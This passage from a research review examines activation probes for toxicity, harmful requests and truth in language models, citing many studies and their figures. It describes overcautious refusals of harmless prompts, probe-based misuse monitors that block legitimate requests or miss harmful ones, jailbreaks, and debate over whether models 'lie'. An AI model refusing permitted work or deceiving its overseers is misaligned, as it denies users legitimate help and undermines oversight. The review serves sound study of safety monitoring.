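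A linear probe can also do well when the typical neuron is close to useless, because it combines many neurons. Suppose a neuron's responses to toxic and to harmless text follow bell curves of the same width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to $d \approx 0.18$. If 100 such neurons made independent errors, averaging them would cut the noise by a factor of 10 and raise $d$ to 1.8, for an AUROC of 0.90. Real neurons make correlated errors, so the gain would be smaller.

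The studies also differ on which layers to use. In Shaik et al.'s clustering, the best layers were in the middle to late part of each model, and before the final layers in models that generate text. Lee et al. and Yang et al. used the last layer for their probes.

Beniwal and Singh looked at five instruction-tuned or small chat-style models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions of the same meaning. For each layer, they averaged the activations for toxic and for neutral texts and added up the absolute differences:

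$$S^\ell = \sum_i \left|\mu^\ell_{\text{toxic},i} - \mu^\ell_{\text{neutral},i}\right|.$$

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the differences were largest in the feed-forward blocks of the first few layers, with a second rise near the end. A separate method that compares gradient sizes for toxic and neutral inputs pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and to layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers concluded that toxicity is hard to pinpoint because the pattern changes from model to model.

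Unlike a probe, their score ignores how much activations vary within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by 10 in one layer, where individual texts vary by 100, and by 1 in another, where texts vary by 0.5. The first layer's score would be ten times higher, even though the second layer separates the classes far better. Large differences in a layer may therefore mean only that its activations are large.

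The remaining view is that toxicity occupies a subspace of several directions, each combining many neurons. Lee and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to their 128 vectors. The first direction promotes insults and obscenities. The second and third promote mostly sexual words, and the third leans towards words about women, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. Jigsaw's annotators had grouped insults, obscenity and threats under a single label, so it is unsurprising that a probe trained on that label is close to vectors for rather different things, including sexual words, which need not be insulting.

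Shaik and colleagues also arrive at directions, by a route that separates detecting toxic text from producing it. They decompose the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, which gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$, and then compare the model's activations before toxic and before harmless tokens in its own output:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[v_i \cdot h].$$

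This is a difference of means, computed separately along each direction. They argue that earlier methods damaged models by suppressing neurons that only recognise toxicity as well as the components that produce it. The difference between recognising and producing toxicity also matters for probes, because most toxicity probes were trained on text the model was given rather than text it generated.

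The evidence suggests that the toxicity signal is spread over many neurons, though a few are good detectors on their own. The best reach an AUROC of about 0.9, which is impressive for single neurons that nobody trained to detect toxicity. But Yang and colleagues' results imply that the neurons most closely aligned with the probe account for less than half of the reduction in toxicity when a model becomes less toxic.

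### Toxic text in the training data

How well a probe can read toxicity may also depend on how much toxic text the model saw in training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tests this with a series of models that share the architecture of Olmo-1B, a fully open 1-billion-parameter model. They were trained on data with a rising share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that the researchers treat as almost completely toxic. The researchers raised the share to 25%, a level they call exaggerated and do not recommend, so that the best proportion would fall inside the range.

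They fitted probes to every attention head in models trained with and without the 4chan posts, and concluded that toxic training data gives toxicity a cleaner linear representation. Scores on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell toxic statements about social groups from harmless ones, rose steadily with the share of toxic data. General ability, measured with MMLU exam questions, improved only when that share was moderate.

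One explanation is that a model has more features than dimensions, so some features have to share directions, and rare ones are likely to share the most. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for angry but harmless text. A harmless complaint with a strength of 5 along the angry-text direction would then score 3 on a toxicity probe. If toxic text is common enough in training for the two directions to become perpendicular, the same complaint would score 0. If so, removing all toxic text from the training data could make the remaining toxicity harder to detect.

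The experiment used one small architecture and one source of toxic text. Posts on 4chan share slang and formatting as well as abuse, so part of the improvement might come from the classifier recognising the forum's style. Testing on ToxiGen makes that less likely, because its statements don't look like forum posts. It is unclear whether a few percent of toxic data would have the same effect on a much larger model, which has more dimensions, so its features may not have to share them as much.

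## Does a toxicity classifier detect harm in general?

A toxicity classifier learns to recognise insulting, hateful or threatening language, not harm in general. A polite request for help with a fraud contains no such language. Probes trained on harmful requests come closer to detecting harm in general, but they often fail on requests from another dataset. Some studies also use "toxic" for any prompt that a model should not answer, which obscures the difference between toxic language and harmful requests.

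### Toxic wording, harmful requests and refusals

A prompt's wording may be toxic, answering it may help someone cause harm, and the model may refuse to answer it. Any of these can happen without the other two.

| Prompt | Toxic wording | Harmful request | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some idiot designed this garbage printer. How do I clear a paper jam?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Please write a friendly email asking a customer to confirm her bank password." | No | Yes | No, if the model complies |
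| "How can I kill a Python process?" | No | No | Yes, if the model is overcautious |

The last prompt comes from XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful prompts that use similar words. Lee and colleagues' probe classified online comments with 94% accuracy but learned only the first property.

### From one toxicity dataset to another

Toxicity classifiers often transfer poorly even to other collections of hateful text. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) fine-tuned two small models, BERT-base and OPT-125M, on four sets of social-media posts. HateXplain and OLID contain openly hateful or offensive posts, while IHC and SBIC contain veiled hostility such as sarcasm, euphemism and insinuation.

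The table gives BERT's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the hateful and harmless classes. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the examples of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. The last column gives the macro F1 when two averages of BERT's activations, one for hateful and one for harmless posts, replace its own classifier. Each average uses up to 500 labelled posts from the test dataset's training portion. A new post gets the label of the average its activations are more similar to.

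| Trained on | Tested on | BERT's own classifier | Averages from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (open) | HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| HateXplain (open) | OLID (open) | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| HateXplain (open) | IHC (veiled) | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| HateXplain (open) | SBIC (veiled) | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| OLID (open) | OLID | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLID (open) | HateXplain (open) | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| OLID (open) | IHC (veiled) | 0.56 | 0.57 |
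| OLID (open) | SBIC (veiled) | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The classifiers also did badly on the other set of open insults, so veiled wording is only part of the problem. The datasets have different sources and define hate differently. The improvement from 0.43 to 0.71 on SBIC shows that the activations contained more information about the distinction than BERT's classifier used, but it required labelled posts from SBIC.

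These models were small, and fine-tuning had changed their activations. No published test seems to have used a probe on a large model, without fine-tuning it, to measure transfer from open to veiled insults. Proskurina and colleagues tested a kind of transfer in the opposite direction, from unsafe content in general to hate. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, a model trained to flag many kinds of unsafe content. When they counted its "unsafe" verdicts as "hateful", it classified only 47% of the OLID posts correctly.

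Transfer between languages seems to work better. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained toxicity classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They added up each feature's activations over a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to these yes-or-no values. The classifier trained and tested on English had an F1 above 0.99. English classifiers did moderately worse on Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian than classifiers trained on those languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that toxicity features overlap between languages, mostly in the middle layers, but that the overlap is uneven and depends partly on how distant the languages are.

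### From toxic comments to harmful requests

No published study appears to have trained an activation probe on toxic comments and tested it on harmful requests. The closest evidence concerns Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that uses only text. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the paper's own detector, ToxicDetector, on seven kinds of prompt. The table gives F1 scores, with ToxicDetector's averaged over seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

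| Kind of prompt | Perspective API | ToxicDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Misleading information | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Illegal activities | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Political lobbying | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Harmful speech | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Insults | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Perspective API did worst on prompts whose harm lies in the purpose of the request. Its F1 and false-alarm rates are consistent with it catching 33 of 50 insults but only one of 50 information-leakage prompts, if the test had 50 toxic and 100 harmless prompts of each kind. A probe trained on toxic comments might do better, since activations can hold information about a request's purpose, but its labels wouldn't train it to use that information.

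ToxicDetector uses a much wider definition of toxicity, so its high scores don't show that toxicity and harm are the same thing. Liu and colleagues call a prompt toxic if it causes a model to produce harmful, unethical or inappropriate responses. Their examples include a request for a bomb-making tutorial, which contains no insult.

To build the detector, they had a language model describe each toxic sample in one general sentence, called a concept prompt. They then asked for varied versions and kept those that were not too similar to the existing ones, until no new ones appeared. The detector takes the activation at the last token in every layer, for both the user's prompt and each concept prompt, and multiplies the two vectors number by number:

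$$f = \mathrm{concat}\left(\left\{e_u^{(l)} \odot e_t^{(l)}\right\}_{l=1}^{L}\right).$$

Here $e_u^{(l)}$ is the user prompt's activation at layer $l$, $e_t^{(l)}$ is the concept prompt's, and $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product. If the two activations were (2,−1) and (3,2), the features would be (6,−2). A neural network with five layers and about 300 million parameters then classifies the features as toxic or benign. The paper's introduction describes a smaller set of features, the largest inner product in each layer.

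ToxicDetector was 97.6% accurate on Liu and colleagues' main collection of 1,750 toxic prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones from real users. A network of that size could easily memorise the training half. The harmless prompts were everyday requests, so the network may have learned to recognise sensitive topics rather than harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, which contains profanity, threats and flirtation, its accuracy was 96.4%. Liu and colleagues present this as a test of generalisation, but they describe training on half of the data and testing on the rest. If they did that separately for each dataset, the second score isn't evidence of transfer.

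More recent detectors are much smaller. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 is 99% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of harmful content, and 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. Other researchers use linear probes, or classify prompts by their similarity to average activations, as Zhao and colleagues do below.

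### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A probe trained on harmful requests may learn to predict refusal instead of harm, because chat models refuse most of those in the usual datasets. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the fixed markers that the chat format adds after it. The model has processed the whole instruction by either token. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. Much of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form at the markers.

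For each token, they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored other instructions by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

If an activation has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and 0.5 with the second, its score is 0.3, which puts it on the refused, harmful side.

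Harm and refusal coincide in both averages, so the mismatched cases help show which of the two the activations track. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly fell on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it had refused fell on the harmless side. At the last marker, the two groups switched sides, so their positions followed refusal instead of harm, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

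The difference between the averages gives a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the last marker. The average cosine between the two directions in Llama 2 was about 0.1. As with truth probes, a low cosine doesn't prove much, but a steering test gives stronger evidence.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse most of them, up to 94% and 100% respectively. Zhao and colleagues then asked whether the user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the harmfulness direction cannot simply promote the words of a refusal, because here it promoted "Certainly".

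The harmfulness score, averaged over all layers, also served as a detector. Building the detector took only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares its accuracy on the mismatched cases with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model.

| Model | Harmless but refused: harmfulness score | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: harmfulness score | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 |
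|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 84% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2 | 92% | 50% | 55% | 59% |

The score is good at identifying harmless requests that were refused, but it missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted. The models may have accepted the missed requests because their activations did not represent them as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. The probes were highly accurate, but each had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the models represent 55 distinct kinds of harm.

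### Harm probes on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence against a general harm probe in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with harmful questions from one of two other datasets. The table also includes their tests on altered prompts and on XSTest, some of which used fewer models and other training sets.

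| Test prompts | Correct answer | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Both | 99–100% |
| Ordinary instructions from a new source (Dolly) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench, a new set of harmful requests | Harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, a new set of harmful requests | Harmful | 0–43% |
| Harmful requests with the harmful content replaced | Harmless | 8–37% |
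| The same harmless versions, reworded | Harmless | 83–100% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | Harmless | 20–60% |

Larger models did not help. With one of the training sets, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none of the HarmBench requests. Using the first or middle layer, a different type of classifier, or the base version of the model also made little difference.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, the probes classified most of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings of harmful instructions. The errors on XSTest suggest that they had also learned trigger words such as "kill". A simple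 classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, so the probes could have scored well there without learning anything deeper.

The rewording test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that classified every request as harmless would score 100% on it. Rewording harmful requests in the same way would show whether the probe still detects them.

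The collapse on HarmBench and AdvBench also doesn't show that the probes lost all information about harm. These datasets contain only harmful requests, so a shift in the scores could have caused it even if the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

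### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a test in which single words were less predictive of the label. The probes were trained on XSTest using activations from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On held-out types of XSTest prompt, their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they detected something beyond the wording.

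The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but aren't, together with openly harmful ones. The text-only classifier had 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The threshold carried over much less well than the ranking, since one that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench ones.

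The same probes transferred well to new versions of a model without retraining. Their AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 in the chat versions and in the distilled versions, which were trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. So in these models, changing the test prompts reduced the probes' performance more than changing the model version did.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had altered two of the models to refuse less. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one that resembled it in topic and form. For example, one request could ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

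The AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. The original thresholds still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but correct ordering within pairs doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will work across them. For example, if the harmful and legitimate requests score 10 and 8 in one pair and 6 and 4 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 6 also blocks the legitimate one at 8. Even with new thresholds fitted to the pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate requests blocked) was 23% to 33%.

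Other classifiers trained on the broad data blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. In the three models where Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, the probes separated harmful from legitimate requests. The activations therefore contained this information, but broad training data had not led the probes to use it. For requests on sensitive topics, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca detects the topic more than the harm.

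### Long inputs and conversations

Length causes a separate problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short inputs to detect misuse of Google's Gemini models failed to generalise to long ones. One plausible reason, for probes that average a score over all tokens, is dilution. A 20-token request with a score of 5 per token averages 5 on its own. If it follows a document of 1,980 tokens that each score −1, the average is

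$$\frac{20 \times 5 - 1980 \times 1}{2000} = -0.94.$$

Training on long inputs helps, but the Google researchers found it cost over ten times as much for similar results. They therefore looked for probe designs that learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. They say their work does not fully solve the shift to conversations with several turns.

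## What else could the classifier be detecting?

A truth or toxicity classifier may be detecting the wording of its examples, how probable they are as text, or whether most people would agree with them. Wording is the easiest to test, because researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and measure its accuracy. On some well-known datasets, such a classifier labels nearly all the examples correctly. The other possibilities are harder to test, because the true statements that researchers can label with confidence also tend to be probable and widely believed.

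### Probes that memorise

A probe may also score well by memorising, which control tasks can reveal. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced such tasks. Their real task was to read a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising each word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

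$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses this as an objection, arguing that if the probe did all the memorising, it should learn the control task equally well from any activations.

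Truth probes need a different kind of control. Random tags work for words because the same words recur in the test data. Most test statements are new, so a probe trained on randomly labelled statements would perform at chance on them, and selectivity would only restate how far the real probe is above chance. A better control tests for a particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that only position could help them predict success. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average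 of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for truth could shuffle the labels among statements that share a template.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives high selectivity too much weight as a sign that the activations encode the property itself. If every true statement in a dataset were shorter than every false one, a probe that detected length would score perfectly on the real labels and at chance on random ones, so it would look highly selective.

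### How far wording alone can go

To catch cues like length, researchers train a text-only baseline on the same examples. The choice of baseline matters because a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. The usual version counts the words in each text, gives more weight to words that few of the texts contain (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tried single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, then compared its probes with the best of the four.

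In the preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Garg (2026) applied this check to the statements that Marks and Tegmark used for their truth probes. Within a single dataset, a classifier using only word and character sequences was near chance on most topics, with an accuracy of 0.46 on cities and 0.53 on companies. It did somewhat better on Spanish translations (0.65). On number comparisons, it reached 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", because a sentence that ends in "larger than" followed by a small number, for example, is usually true whatever the first number is. A probe's 99% accuracy on held-out number comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth.

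Testing transfer between datasets is more informative, because a cue in one set of sentences may be missing from another. Garg trained the text-only classifier on one dataset, tested it on a second, and compared the result with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
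| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Affirmative city statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg calls the text-only score the floor and the best achievable score the ceiling, and measures how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

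$$U = \frac{R_{\text{probe}} - R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Nobody can compute the true ceiling for these statements, so Garg sets it to 1. For the first row,

$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = \frac{0.48}{0.51} \approx 0.94.$$

With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is the share of the text-only classifier's errors that the probe removes. The classifier is wrong on 51% of the translations and the probe on 3%, and 1 − 0.03/0.51 is again 0.94. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the same arithmetic with a control task's error in place of the text-only error. The score is approximate, as Garg says. A ceiling of 1 may be too high, which lowers $U$, and a better text classifier might also lower it by raising the floor.

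The first two rows are the best evidence that truth probes detect more than wording, because a cue such as "than fifty" cannot help a probe with Spanish vocabulary.

The formula breaks down in the last two rows, where the floor is well below chance. For the 70B model in the last row, it would give a score of 0.55, as if the probe had covered more than half of the distance, but an accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss. For these rows, Garg instead compares the accuracies directly. Text alone scores 0.00 because the cue reverses. A small second number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false.

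The 13B model's probe, at 0.07, reverses almost as completely. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false comparisons separate in opposite directions for the two phrases in this model. A direction that encoded only whether the first number is bigger would produce the same result, because a bigger first number makes the comparison true with one phrase and false with the other. The two apparent truth directions may therefore have been a single direction for size. A probe trained on both phrases cannot use size in this way to tell true comparisons from false ones.

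The text-only classifier has no knowledge of the world, so the gap between floor and ceiling covers everything a language model adds to the words, including which words tend to go together. A high $U$ therefore rules out surface cues, but the activation classifier could still be detecting something other than truth, such as how commonly the words occur together.

### Toxic words

Word counts alone detect toxicity very well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier on the 10,000 most useful words and word pairs, with no activations, and reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on datasets of toxic text and of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules). On toxicity it reached 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. Word counts did less well on sentiment, scoring 0.83 against 0.97 for a method that used activations, because a list of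 words doesn't capture that "not bad" is praise.

A floor of 0.904 leaves little room for a probe to show anything more. By Garg's formula, a toxicity probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the same data would cover

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.904}{1 - 0.904} \approx 0.48$$

of the remaining distance. Garg did not include toxicity, and no study seems to have made this correction for the Jigsaw-trained probes with accuracies above 90%. Since those accuracies are also close to what a classifier would get by never flagging anything, they are weak evidence that the probe reads more than vocabulary.

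There is also some evidence from inside the models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) broke activations into sparse features, as the sparse autoencoders described earlier do, and tried to predict a toxicity probe's scores from them. Two features in the earliest layer, each active in about half of the prompts, had the most influence on the predictions. When either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points, and without them it changed sign. The researchers describe these as lexical features, which respond to particular words, and conclude that a small set of them largely explains the probe's confidence.

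The predicted scores and the probe's scores ranked the prompts similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and a peak of 0.86. The match is imperfect, so other information may also contribute to the probe's scores.

Wording also poses a different problem for toxicity than for truth. A cue such as "than fifty" has nothing to do with whether a statement is true, so a probe that relies on it isn't measuring truth. But an insult is toxic partly because of its words, and annotators respond to those words when they label comments, so a probe that detects slurs detects a real part of toxicity. It may still misclassify a slur that someone quotes in order to object to it, or miss contempt that a writer expresses politely.

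Testing on new data would show whether activations help with these cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) ran this test for a different label, whether a conversation is high-stakes. A classifier based on word counts, trained on artificial conversations, did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets than a probe trained on the same conversations. For toxicity, the comparison would have to include veiled hostility, which a list of slurs doesn't help detect.

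### Probability, popular belief and the labeller's knowledge

Suppose a truth probe passes every test of wording. It may still be detecting something else that the model has learned.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Probable as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Italy. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The colour red makes bulls angry. | No | Yes | Yes |

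A dataset of sentences like the first cannot separate the three properties. The second sentence separates truth from probability. Probability correlates positively with the truth labels of affirmative city statements and negatively with those of negated ones, so a probe that detects only probability should fail on negations. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements score 0.96 to 0.99 on negated translations, which is good evidence that they don't detect only probability, at least for simple facts.

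Popular belief is much harder to exclude. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, researchers can only label claims that are settled and unambiguous, and such claims, when true, also tend to be easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but these other properties overlap with truth because of which claims researchers can choose. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" would help to separate them, but nobody can say how to label it.

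Misconceptions such as the one about bulls are the obvious way to test whether a probe detects truth or popular belief, because experts agree they are false but many people believe them. The available results are inconclusive. In two small models, a direction trained on school science questions failed on the popular errors in TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the direction tracked popular belief, but it might have failed for many other reasons. A cleaner experiment would train a probe on uncontroversial facts, then compare its scores for misconceptions with its scores for their corrections in the same wording.

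Third, the classifier could be detecting the labeller's knowledge. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report that replicates several probing methods, warns that training on true and false labels encourages a probe to predict what humans would call correct instead of what the model believes. Suppose a model has learned 900 of 1,000 statements correctly and 100 wrongly. A probe that read the model's estimates perfectly would be 90% accurate. If some accidental feature of the dataset identified the 100 statements the model had learned wrongly, a probe that also used that feature would score higher, and training would favour it even though its predictions would be further from the model's beliefs.

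A probe can disagree with a model's answer without the model lying. Probes often judge statements more accurately than the model's own answers do, and some researchers have concluded from this that models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question that inference and look for other reasons a probe and an output might disagree. For example, the model may be unsure. If it gives a true statement a probability of 0.48 and a probe trained on thousands of labels gives it 0.55, the two fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 boundary.

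### Looking for truth without labels

If labels bring in the labeller's knowledge, a method without labels might avoid the problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed one, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activations of both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the final word. A linear probe turns the results into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises, over all questions,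 the average of

$$\big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always assigning 0.5 to both, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

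The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first row and means "Yes". The loss can't determine which end of the direction is "true", since swapping the two ends leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

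Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss by detecting properties other than truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, with $h = 1$ if it does and 0 if not. If the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe achieves the lowest possible loss even though it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

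The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to represent them, or training might find truth first, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for CCS and for two other methods that don't use labels. Those two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some of them did so perfectly.

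In a second, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, and almost half of the CCS probes detected her view on the one topic where it mattered. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to make Alice express her opinion more insistently.

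The activations still contained the right answer, since positive and negative reviews formed separate groups within each of Alice's two opinions, but her opinion was the more prominent split. CCS finds whichever consistent feature stands out, which may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by grouping the activations and normalising each group separately, which should remove distractions that divide the texts into obvious clusters. This method can't distinguish a model's own estimate from its representation of what Alice believes.

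Training with labels would have kept the classifier from detecting "Banana", because a random word doesn't predict the labels. But labels only rule out features that disagree with them somewhere in the training data, and popular belief rarely disagrees with them.

### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

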